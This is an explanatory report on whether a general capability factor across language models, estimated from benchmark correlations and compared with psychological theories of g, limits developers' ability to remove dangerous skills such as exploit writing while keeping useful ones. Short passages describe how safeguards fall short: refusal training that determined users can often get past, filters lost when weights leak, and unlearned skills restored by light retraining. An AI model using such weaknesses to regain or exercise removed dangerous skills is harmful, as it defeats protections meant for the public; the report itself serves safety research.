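# What a general capability factor in language models implies for removing dangerous skills selectively

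## What is a general factor, and why might it make dangerous skills hard to remove?

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that summarises how test-takers differ across many tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed a single underlying quantity, which psychologists still call g, to explain this. Researchers have since applied the same statistics to large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text. The models are the test-takers, and the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

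Like schoolchildren, language models that are good at one task tend to be good at others. This suits most users, but it is awkward for developers who want to remove a dangerous skill and keep the useful ones. A model that can repair software may also be able to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in someone else's software. A model that helps a biologist work out why an experiment failed may do the same for someone growing a pathogen. If a single ability underlies both the useful skill and the dangerous one, developers may not be able to remove only the dangerous one.

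### From a table of scores to one factor

The scores below are percentages from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its newest public model. The first two benchmarks test programming, the third business workflows and the fourth scientific research tasks.

| Model | FrontierCode | FrontierSWE | AutomationBench | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1 | 69.9 | 51.4 | 74.6 |
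| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4 | 56.3 | 31.4 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 62.3 | 42.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 65.5 | 41.4 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1 | 61.2 | 53.9 | 64.8 |

Fable 5.1 comes last in every column and Fable 5.2 comes first in three of the four. The correlation coefficient puts a number on this sort of agreement. It is 1 when two columns rise and fall in perfect step, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Working it out for every pair of columns gives a correlation matrix:

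| | FrontierCode | FrontierSWE | AutomationBench | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| FrontierSWE | 0.90 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| AutomationBench | 0.70 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 1 |

Every entry in the table is positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the term only when each correlation is based on at least five models, so the table only just qualifies.

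This example also favors the idea of a general factor. On the same page, scores for office work (AA-Briefcase) and for reading charts (Chartography) correlate at about −0.06, so the full set of benchmarks does not form a perfect positive manifold. Much of the agreement in the example comes from the two Fable models at the extremes; the other three models finish in a different order on each of the four benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) offers stronger evidence from a larger sample, finding that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models.

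What does it mean for one factor to "carry" the variance? Suppose someone throws away a model's four scores, keeps a single number in their place, and then tries to reconstruct the four from it. The one-factor model is the recipe for the reconstruction:

xᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the score of model i on test j, rescaled so that the average model gets 0 and one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) equals 1. Each model has a single gᵢ, its score on the general factor, on the same scale. The loading λⱼ is the correlation between test j and the factor. The residual eᵢⱼ is the part of the score that the general factor does not predict.

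The recipe assumes that residuals are uncorrelated with the factor and that the residuals of different tests are uncorrelated with each other. In *Factor Models*, Shalizi (2016) derives from these assumptions that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If we multiply each model's score on one test by its score on the other and average over all the models, every term with a residual in it averages to zero and the average of g² is 1, which leaves only the product of the two loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should therefore correlate at 0.72. This rule is demanding when there are many tests, since ten loadings have to reproduce forty-five correlations. If two tests still correlate after accounting for the factor, they have something else in common and one factor is not enough.

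The same equation splits each test's variance, which the rescaling has set to 1, into λⱼ² from the factor and 1 − λⱼ² from the residual. If a test has a loading of 0.9, the factor accounts for 81% of its variance and the residual for 19%. The average of the squared loadings over all the tests is the factor's share of the total variance.

For the table above, that share is 84%, and the loadings are 0.93, 0.95, 0.83 and 0.95. AutomationBench has the lowest loading because its scores follow the factor less closely. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon is close to average on the factor, which predicts a score of about 45% on AutomationBench, but it scored 53.9%. The difference of nearly nine points is the model's residual. We can't tell from the calculation whether it reflects a real strength or a quirk of the benchmark.

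These figures come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. As Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, this method treats all of that variance as shared, including the errors of single tests. Factor analysis fits the equation with its residual term, so some variance can be specific to each test.

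The value gᵢ describes where a model stands relative to other models. A table with only one model has no correlations, and therefore no general factor, however able that model is.

### Removing a skill and blocking it

Selective removal is any attempt to lower one skill in a model while keeping the others. The material on which the model should become bad is the forget domain, and the material on which it should stay as it was is the retain domain. Developers and researchers have five main ways to go about it:

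- Unlearning changes the weights of an already trained model, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge or skill.
- Data filtering leaves documents about the subject out of the training data.
- Localisation steers the subject into a marked set of weights during training, so that the developer can delete them afterwards.
- Not training on the skill means giving the model no direct practice at the dangerous task, as Anthropic did for offensive cyber tasks with its model Claude Opus 5, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek.
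- Domain restriction builds a model, or limits an existing one, so that it is able in one field only.

All five aim at the skill itself. Most of the protection on commercial models instead leaves the skill in place and makes it harder to use. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it. Filters on a system's inputs and outputs suppress it. The paper also counts training a model to refuse as suppression, even though it changes the weights, because determined users can often still draw the behaviour out.

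*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which send many flagged questions to less capable models. Organisations doing defensive security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, which scored 89.6% on a cybersecurity benchmark called CVE Rediscovery. So when a Fable user gets a weak answer about a software flaw, it is because of a safeguard, and the skill is still in the model's weights.

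Filters may be good enough for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. They offer much less protection if the developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters. Removing a dangerous skill is appealing largely because a model that has truly lost the skill doesn't need filters to block it.

### Three ways to fall short

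*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets a high standard. After unlearning, a model should keep none of the targeted knowledge or behaviour, and its performance on unrelated tasks should not change. An attempt can miss that standard in three ways, which need different tests.

Collateral loss happens when skills that should have stayed get worse. Researchers look for it by running the same benchmarks on the retain domain before and after the change. The choice of benchmarks matters because losses are most likely close to the target. A model whose knowledge of virology has been removed may still pass a test of general knowledge while doing worse at the rest of biology.

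Remaining skill is the part of the targeted skill that survives because general ability supports it. It appears on tasks in the forget domain that the removal did not specifically cover. For example, a model that has lost every fact about a certain class of software flaw will fail a quiz on the subject, but it may well find such a flaw if it can still read unfamiliar code closely and notice that something is wrong.

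Restoration means that a removed skill returns, either after further training or when the model receives or infers the missing information. Tests run right after the removal cannot detect it, so evaluators have to try to bring the skill back and record how much training or information that takes. Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of further training restored the skill, and they expect capable models to rebuild some dangerous skills from harmless knowledge.

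A leak may have causes other than general ability. A skill may come back quickly because the unlearning method only hid it and left traces in the weights, in which case its return is evidence of a flaw in the method and very little evidence about general ability. Other skills may be lost because the edit was clumsy, and a dangerous skill may survive filtering because the filter missed some documents. Before counting any of these results against selective removal in principle, researchers have to show that general ability caused it, which requires a comparison with, for example, a better method or a model that never saw the material.

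### The argument in premises

The case for thinking that selective removal cannot work cleanly goes as follows:

1. Across language models, scores on very different tests correlate strongly, and one general factor summarises most of the differences.
2. The correlation comes from one shared ability, which each model has to some degree and uses in all the tests.
3. Dangerous skills draw on that same ability.
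4. Therefore selective removal must leak. If it lowers the shared ability, other skills suffer. If it leaves the shared ability alone, part of the dangerous skill remains, or the model can acquire it again.

Premise 1 is a statistical claim. Scores from many models can show whether it is true, though the answer will depend on which models and benchmarks are included.

Premise 2 is a causal claim, and it does not follow from premise 1. Krakauer distinguishes a g that summarises correlations from a g that produces them, and Shalizi says Spearman committed a fallacy when he inferred a real general factor from a pattern that fit one. Mechanisms other than a general factor can make test scores rise together. For language models, the obvious candidates are shared training text and model size, and Kearns suspects that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. The evidence relevant to premise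 2 concerns these mechanisms and comes from the long dispute over human intelligence and from the way developers build models.

Premise 3 combines a statistical claim with a causal one. The statistical claim is that tests of dangerous skills have high loadings on the general factor. The causal claim is that a model writing an exploit uses the same ability it uses for ordinary programming. The best evidence for the causal claim would be a dangerous skill that grew without training aimed at it. Anthropic describes such a case in Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model with no specific cyber training whose skill in that area "likely reflects general capability gains". How far the skill grew, and which parts of it lagged behind, matters more than the fact that it grew.

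The conclusion is also causal. Premise 1 compares many unmodified models, whereas the conclusion predicts what happens to one model when somebody changes it. Experiments with unlearning, filtering, localisation and narrow models test that prediction directly. One clean removal of a serious skill from a capable model would refute the word "must" in the conclusion, but many failed attempts might show only that the available tools are poor.

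The statistics alone do not show that a dangerous skill is hard to remove. In a hypothetical case, if an exploit-writing benchmark has a loading of 0.9 on the general factor, a model two standard deviations above average on that factor has a predicted score 1.8 standard deviations above average. To make this model no better at exploits than the average model, while leaving everything else unchanged, a developer needs a residual of −1.8. Residuals on such a test have a standard deviation of about 0.44, so this one would be roughly four standard deviations below zero. No model in an ordinary sample will have such a residual. But the equation sets no lower limit on residuals, and an ordinary sample contains no models from which someone has tried to remove the skill. There is a lower limit only if λⱼgᵢ represents a real contribution from shared ability inside the model, one that persists when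 all the specialised knowledge is gone. Premises 2 and 3 supply that limit.

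## How strongly are language models' abilities correlated?

Language models' abilities are very strongly correlated. In recent analyses, a single factor accounts for between about 50% and 90% of the variance in benchmark scores. This share matters for selective removal because it shows how uneven a model's abilities usually are. If the factor accounts for 90% of the variance in a test's scores, the standard deviation of the residuals is about 0.32 times that of the scores, compared with 0.71 times if it accounts for 50%.

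### Early analyses

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. Most pairs of tasks correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.56. Using a procedure that balances fit against simplicity, the researchers identified three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together the three explained 82% of the variance.

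These factors are correlated, so they don't rule out a general one. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. When psychologists find correlated factors in human test scores, they usually explain the correlations with a higher-level general factor, g. Reasoning and language modelling correlated more weakly, at 0.22, with a confidence interval that included zero. Models that had been instruction-tuned, meaning further trained to follow instructions, also tended to reason better but predict text worse.

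The sample was too small to establish these results firmly. The factor model scored 0.70 on a common index of how well a model fits the data, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

Studies in 2024 used larger samples. An analysis of 591 models and 12 tests, which Krakauer cites for comparison, found an average correlation of 0.73 and a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 base models (models that have not yet had instruction tuning) on eight benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The first was roughly a weighted average of all eight scores, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming. Using these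 components and data from models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues could predict how well the much stronger GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, which require a model to take a series of actions.

### Recent figures

Krakauer's data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and the end of 2025, but 58% of the scores are missing. The main figure of 90% therefore comes from the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions).

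*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* took its scores for 156 models from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models. All ten benchmarks loaded highly on a single factor, with loadings from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, avoided empty cells by running the tests themselves. Their dataset, WILD, contains 65 models' answers to the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, partly because such models cost more to test.

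*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research group Epoch AI, uses the data behind the group's capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks. It keeps only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The tests are unusually varied and include computer use, video and a factory-building game.

Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (*AGC-Bench*, 2026) asked whether creativity in language models is also a single ability. They tested 83 models on 67 datasets and averaged the results into scores for six areas, including humour, storytelling and scientific ideas.

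| Analysis | Models | Tests | Method | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | Principal components | 90% |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 6 area averages | Factor analysis | 81.5% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 tasks | Principal components | almost 70% |
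| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | benchmarks since 2023 | Principal components | about 50% |

### Why the percentages differ

Some of the spread is arithmetic. Suppose that K tests all correlate with one another at r. The first principal component then accounts for this share of the variance:

share = r + (1 − r)/K

The second term raises the first component's share of the variance when there are few tests. Even if five tests had no correlation at all, the first component would explain a fifth of the variance. At an average correlation of 0.71, it explains 77% with five tests and 71% with a hundred. Krakauer's 90% on five tests corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88, which is still very high. The second term adds almost nothing for WILD, which has 163 tasks.

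Noise also matters, because it weakens correlations. A model that gets half of 100 questions right could easily have scored five points higher or lower by luck, and several of WILD's tasks have 100 questions or fewer. Beaty and colleagues, by contrast, averaged many datasets before looking for a factor, which cancelled out much of the noise.

The choice of tests can have a larger effect than either. A set of similar tests will have a strong first factor whatever they measure, and that factor need not be the general one. The creativity scores, for example, correlated at only 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and at 0.55 with a test of abstract reasoning. In the 156-model analysis, MMLU-Pro had a loading of 0.83 on the general factor. If the creativity scores measured only that factor, their correlation with MMLU-Pro should also be about 0.83. The comparison is rough because the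 two samples contain different models, but the gap suggests that one factor can explain 81.5% of the variance within a field even when that field is fairly independent of others.

The correlations also depend on how widely the models in the sample vary in ability. Suppose that two tests measure the same ability, each with independent noise that has a variance of 1. Their correlation is v/(v + 1), where v is the variance of the ability among the models in the sample. If the ability has a standard deviation of 2, v is 4 and the correlation is 0.8. If the standard deviation is 1, v is 1 and the correlation drops to 0.5, even though the tests are the same. WILD includes models with as few as half a billion parameters alongside large commercial ones. A sample of only the best current models would probably show weaker correlations.

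Saturation also narrows the range. When most models score close to the maximum on a test, the remaining differences are small and mostly noise. This may explain why Krakauer found a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, which Krakauer takes as a sign that writing code and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. But in the 156-model analysis, a newer coding test, LiveCodeBench, had a loading of 0.93, which together with MMLU-Pro's 0.83 implies a correlation of about 0.76. The 0.04 seems more likely to come from a handful of recent models that all do well on HumanEval.

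Researchers also handle missing scores differently. Krakauer drops any model with a missing score. Developers tend to stop reporting old benchmarks, so this removes many of the newest models, and 14 of the 19 that remain came out between March 2023 and September 2024. Epoch AI instead estimates each missing score from its five nearest neighbours. These estimates can't show that a model would have done surprisingly badly on a test it never took, so they tend to hide residuals. Epoch AI's share is still the lowest in the table, and the most obvious reason is the variety of its tests.

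### Reasons to distrust a high figure

Factor analysis works best when the test-takers are independent, and language models are not. Developers release the same design in several sizes, or train a new version from an old one. In Burnell and colleagues' study, 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, Cohere and OpenAI. In WILD, 17 of the 65 models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the full set provides less information than 65 unrelated models would. When the models in a family differ mainly in size, their abilities also tend to rise together as they get larger, which looks like a general factor.

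Time has a similar effect, because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything. Any two tests will therefore correlate across a sample that spans several years, even if progress on one is unrelated to progress on the other. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each of Krakauer's five core benchmarks.

Krakauer corrects for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model lies above or below the line. A model then counts as good at mathematics only if it scores above the trend for its release date. After the correction, all ten correlations between the five tests were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

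So the trend explains some of the agreement, but far from all of it. The correction is crude and could remove too little or too much. It assumes that progress follows a straight line, so if progress sped up or leveled off, part of the trend may remain. And if newer models have more of some shared ability, removing the trend also removes part of what the analysis is meant to measure.

Comparing models from the same period is another way around the problem. On the five core tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to specialisation, as developers moved away from a common approach of building ever larger models. That may be right, but the average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so saturation could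 have produced some of the drop, and seven models per period are too few to tell whether it did.

For models released after September 2024, Krakauer finds that the first component explains 64% of the variance on four of the tests. This is a large drop, but it rests on only four models, so it isn't evidence that the general factor is weakening. With random scores for four models on four tests, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average, because so few points can't spread out in many directions. Krakauer acknowledges that the usual significance test can't be applied here and calls the result descriptive.

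Kearns adjusts for model size instead of release date and finds a larger effect. The dominant factor disappears in a statistical model where size influences several separate capabilities, which in turn produce the scores. This statistical model also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an approach like that of Ruan and colleagues. The general factor could still be real, however. Larger language models might be better at everything because size gives them a shared ability, and adjusting for size would then hide that ability.

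The last worry is that developers work to improve their scores on public benchmarks. If every large company works on the same twenty tests, scores on all twenty will rise together, and companies with more money will be ahead on all of them. Correcting for release date doesn't remove the advantage of having more money. Epoch AI proposes checking whether scores on an unusual test that no developer has prepared for follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual.

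*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* adapts three tests from human neuropsychology, in which the model has to complete abstract patterns, search boxes without repeating itself, and work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks. Developers preparing for each standard benchmark separately would not easily explain this correlation. But when the patterns were pictures, scores on the pattern test had almost no correlation with the standard benchmarks (0.09). Ten models is a small sample, but this result suggests that some skills can be largely independent of the general factor.

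### What remains after removing the factor

Krakauer looks for further structure by subtracting the first component from the five core benchmarks and correlating what is left. Seven of the ten residual correlations are negative, and their average is −0.24. Krakauer concludes that, once the general factor is removed, models gain in one skill at the expense of another.

The average residual correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because the method produces negative correlations by itself. The first component is close to a plain average of the five scores, so a model's residuals must nearly add up to zero. If a model scores above its own average on one test, it has to score below it on others. With K tests of equal weight, this makes the average residual correlation −1/(K − 1), which for five tests is −0.25, almost exactly Krakauer's −0.24.

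The individual pairs are more informative, since some of them lie a long way from −0.25:

| Pair of benchmarks | Residual correlation |
|---|---|
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | +0.59 |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | +0.53 |
| HumanEval and GPQA Diamond | −0.68 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | −0.80 |

Models that do better at competition mathematics than their general level predicts also tend to do better than predicted at advanced science. The same is true of school arithmetic and short programming tasks. The figure of −0.80 for arithmetic and advanced science applies only to the small part of the scores that the general factor doesn't explain. The actual scores on GSM8K and GPQA Diamond still rise together, with a correlation of 0.47 even after correcting for release date.

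Some of these correlations are more stable than others. Krakauer repeated the analysis separately for the two periods with seven models each. The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond hardly changed, from −0.74 to −0.77, while that between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from +0.92 to +0.13.

Researchers usually use parallel analysis to decide whether the leftover structure amounts to a second factor. They shuffle the scores within each column, which destroys any real correlation, and repeat this thousands of times. A component counts only if it is larger than the corresponding component in 95% of the shuffled tables. In Krakauer's data, only the first component passes, and it does so easily. With 19 models or fewer, however, a second factor would have to be large to show up. In WILD, which has more models and far more tasks, up to three components pass.

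Epoch AI finds a second component of borderline significance. Models that score high on it tend to do relatively well on tests of office work and computer use, and relatively poorly on video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's focus on agentic coding produced this profile. The statistics alone can't confirm that explanation, but they show that one company's models can share a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that the general factor doesn't capture.

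A deliberately specialised model can depart much further from the pattern. Krumdick and colleagues predicted each model's scores from a small sample of its answers, and their predictions were worst for Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model built for mathematics. Their errors for this model fell sharply when they allowed for several abilities instead of one.

### How few of the tests concern dangerous skills

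The same experiment gives the best practical evidence that the shared dimension is real. Krumdick and colleagues took models that their statistical method had not seen and asked each one just 16 questions, choosing each question based on the earlier answers. From these answers they predicted the model's scores on 112 tasks that none of the questions came from, with an average error of less than seven percentage points. With 16 questions, a version of the method that modelled one ability did about as well as a version that modelled several, but with 128 questions the second version was more accurate on every task. So a single dimension is enough for a good first guess about a model, but the smaller dimensions contain real information that can be detected with more data.

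Krakauer's factor also depends fairly little on which models are in the sample. Leaving out one model at a time changed its direction by 1.9 degrees on average and 5.6 degrees at most, which would barely affect the models' ranking.

These results concern mostly harmless skills. The ten benchmarks in the 156-model analysis cover science, mathematics, programming, long documents, following instructions and using tools, and none was designed to measure a dangerous skill. Neither were Krakauer's five core benchmarks, although MMLU contains a few questions on virology and computer security. Even WILD, the broadest of the datasets, has only three tasks out of 163 related to dangerous skills: MMLU's sections on computer security and virology, and a set of chemistry questions on toxicity and safety. These tasks make up 940 of its 109,564 questions, less than 1%, and none requires a model to write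 a working exploit or rescue a failed experiment with a pathogen.

Ordinary tests of skills related to dangerous ones have some of the highest loadings on the general factor. In the 156-model analysis, LiveCodeBench and SciCode, which test programming, had loadings of 0.93 and 0.92, and GPQA Diamond had the highest of all. It would be surprising if skill at writing exploits or troubleshooting laboratory work were uncorrelated with this factor. But a dangerous skill's loading could be 0.9 or 0.6, and at 0.6 the factor would leave nearly two-thirds of the variance unexplained. We can't tell from these datasets which is closer, because they contain almost no scores on tests of dangerous skills.

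## What can produce a general factor, besides a single general ability?

A general factor can appear without a general ability when tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities, when abilities help one another grow, or when a few shared limits lower people's scores on many tests. Psychologists developed these explanations as alternatives to Spearman's, and each is precise enough that we can work out what kind of correlations it would produce.

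### Spearman's single ability

Spearman took his best-known figures from boys at an English preparatory school. He had their ranks in four school subjects and in music, and he tested how well they could tell apart two tones of nearly the same pitch.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
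| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

The correlations almost always get smaller from left to right and from top to bottom, a pattern Spearman called a hierarchy. He explained it with one general function and a specific function for each test, as in the one-factor equation. If the loadings are 0.96 for Classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music, the product of two tests' loadings is within 0.06 of their correlation for all fifteen pairs.

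The range of the tests makes this more impressive, since few people would expect an ear for pitch to have much to do with Latin and Greek. At a village school, Spearman compared tests of sight, hearing and touch with ratings of the children's intelligence and common sense. The correlations between the two sets averaged only 0.38, but all the measures were noisy. The ratings correlated with one another at 0.55 and the sensory tests at 0.25. If both sets measured the same thing through noise, the correlation between them should be about √(0.55 × 0.25), or 0.37. Spearman concluded that the senses and the intellect had exactly the same element in common.

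Larger and more varied data sets later refuted the simple version of this theory. Verbal tests, for example, correlate with one another more than their loadings on g predict. Psychologists responded by adding broad abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, and placing g above them. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) reports that g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, and that most researchers still interpret it as a general mechanism that causes the correlations. They disagree about what the mechanism is. Candidates include information-processing speed, working memory (the capacity to hold and use information over a short time), control of attention, and the functioning of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy.

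### Thomson's overlapping samples

Spearman considered whether tests might correlate because small groups of them share an ability. He expected this to produce patches of high correlation surrounded by low ones, which would not form a hierarchy. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, pointed out that this reasoning assumes the groups don't overlap.

To keep psychological disputes out of it, Thomson used dice. He invented ten "tests", each of which was the total of a set of dice, and let some dice count towards several tests. The correlation between two such totals is

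r = shared dice / √(dice in the first test × dice in the second test)

One test had 20 dice and another had 21, with five in common, so they should correlate at 5/√420, or 0.24. Of the 145 dice in the experiment, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 counted towards two to five tests each, so no die came close to being a general factor.

Thomson and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's check for a general factor to the results. A value near 1 was supposed to show that there was a general factor, and the result was 1.04. Thomson also calculated the correlations for a second set of tests that did have a general factor, and they differed from the first set's by only 0.016 on average. It would take more than a thousand test-takers to tell the two sets apart.

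Thomson admitted that he had chosen the overlaps deliberately, and a critic could object that such overlaps were unlikely to occur naturally. In later versions of the theory, each test's elements are drawn at random, which works even better for producing a general factor.

Suppose the mind contains N independent elements, all equally important, and each test uses a random 64% of them. Any two tests then share about 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% of the elements. The dice formula gives their correlation as 0.41N/0.64N, which is 0.64. Every pair has this correlation, so every test has a loading of 0.8. With ten tests, the first principal component accounts for 0.64 + 0.36/10, or about 68% of the variance. Yet only about 1% of the elements appear in all ten tests. With 1,000 elements, each test uses 640, and about 12 of those appear in every test.

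The tests don't have to use equal shares of the elements. If one test uses a fraction p and another a fraction q, they correlate at √p × √q. This is the product rule again, with √p and √q as the loadings, so random sampling satisfies Spearman's criterion even if nobody arranges the overlaps. √p is also the correlation between a test and the sum of all N elements. The general factor therefore tracks a person's total, and two people can have the same total while being strong on very different elements.

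In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Shalizi simulated a version of this model with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 people. A single factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical test did not reject a one-factor model. That share was fairly high for this simulation, since the average over a thousand repetitions was 29%. Shalizi also notes that real intelligence tests fail the same statistical test, so simple random sampling produces scores that fit a single factor better than real ones do.

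Psychologists mostly preferred Spearman's view until Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) took up Thomson's theory again in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that the theory restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. This is fair as a description of the equations, where the total has the same role as Spearman's general ability. But the total is only a sum, so there is nothing further in the mind that a researcher could find, measure or improve separately from the elements.

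The more serious objections are empirical. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports several from earlier critics. Some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, although a narrow test should use few elements. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards seem to need nearly the same elements, but they correlate only modestly, while some tasks that look unrelated correlate highly. A defender can reply that the elements overlap in unexpected places. This reply is hard to refute because nobody has identified the elements, but that also makes the theory hard to test.

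### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, called mutualism. In their model, abilities start out separate in early childhood and become correlated because each one helps others develop. For example, better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make short-term memory more efficient. The mathematics comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another.

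Let xᵢ be a person's current level of ability i. Its growth over time is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. Here aᵢ is the speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach on its own, which depends on resources such as the size of the relevant part of the brain. Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability i gets from ability j. The first term produces growth that levels off as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ. The second adds growth for as long as other abilities are there to help.

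Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ and multiplying by Kᵢ gives the final level:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

So each ability ends up at the level it would have reached alone, plus the help it gets from the other abilities. That final level doesn't depend on how fast the ability grew or where it started.

In the main simulation, 1,000 people each had 16 abilities. The resources Kᵢ were independent of one another, and every Mᵢⱼ was 0.05. The final abilities all correlated at about 0.5, and a model with one factor fitted them well. To see why, we can solve the equation for this case, which gives

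xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2T)/1.05

where T is the sum of the person's sixteen resources. Every ability contains the same 0.2T, and that produces a correlation of 0.51. If someone has one extra unit of the resource for memory, memory itself ends up 1.14 units higher and each of the other fifteen abilities ends up 0.19 higher. As in Thomson's account, people with equally good scores can owe them to different strengths.

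The best evidence for mutualism comes from child development. A long-running study that Nancy Bayley published in 1949 found almost no correlation between test performance in the first three years of life and performance at 18. The correlation rose through childhood and was high from about age 11. Mutualism predicts this, because differences between infants come mostly from starting levels and growth speeds, which stop mattering later. A theory of one lifelong ability needs an additional explanation, and a plausible one is that tests for babies measure very different things from tests for adults.

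Mutualism can also reproduce the broad abilities that Spearman's first theory missed. When van der Maas and colleagues made abilities help each other more within four groups (0.08) than between them (0.02), they got four correlated group factors with a general factor above them. They still got this result when about 5% of the links between abilities were harmful.

With 16 abilities, the model has 240 values of Mᵢⱼ but only 120 correlations to explain, so it can fit far too many patterns of correlation unless something else restricts it. The links also can't be too strong. If all 16 abilities help one another equally, they grow without limit when Mᵢⱼ is above 1/15.

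An ability can have a high loading because it helps many others or because many others help it, so the loading alone doesn't show which explanation is right. In one simulation, the ability that gave the most help had the highest loading. It still had the highest loading when the researchers reversed all the links, so that it received the most help.

### Shared bottlenecks

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway introduced process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they attribute correlations between tests to shared processes, but they also identify many of those processes. Some are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others are executive processes, which control attention in many kinds of task by, for example, keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions. Each test item uses only some of these processes, and no process is used in every item.

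In Thomson's model, a strong element can make up for a weak one. Process overlap theory limits this. Its equation for the probability that a person solves an item, as Conway and colleagues give it, can be written as

P = p₁ × p₂ × …

with one probability for each domain the item needs, such as executive or spatial processing. Within a domain, abilities are added together, so one can compensate for another. Across domains, the probabilities are multiplied. Someone with a 0.9 chance of coping with the executive part of a puzzle and a 0.8 chance of coping with the spatial part will solve it 72% of the time. If the executive figure drops to 0.5, even perfect spatial ability can't raise the total above 50%.

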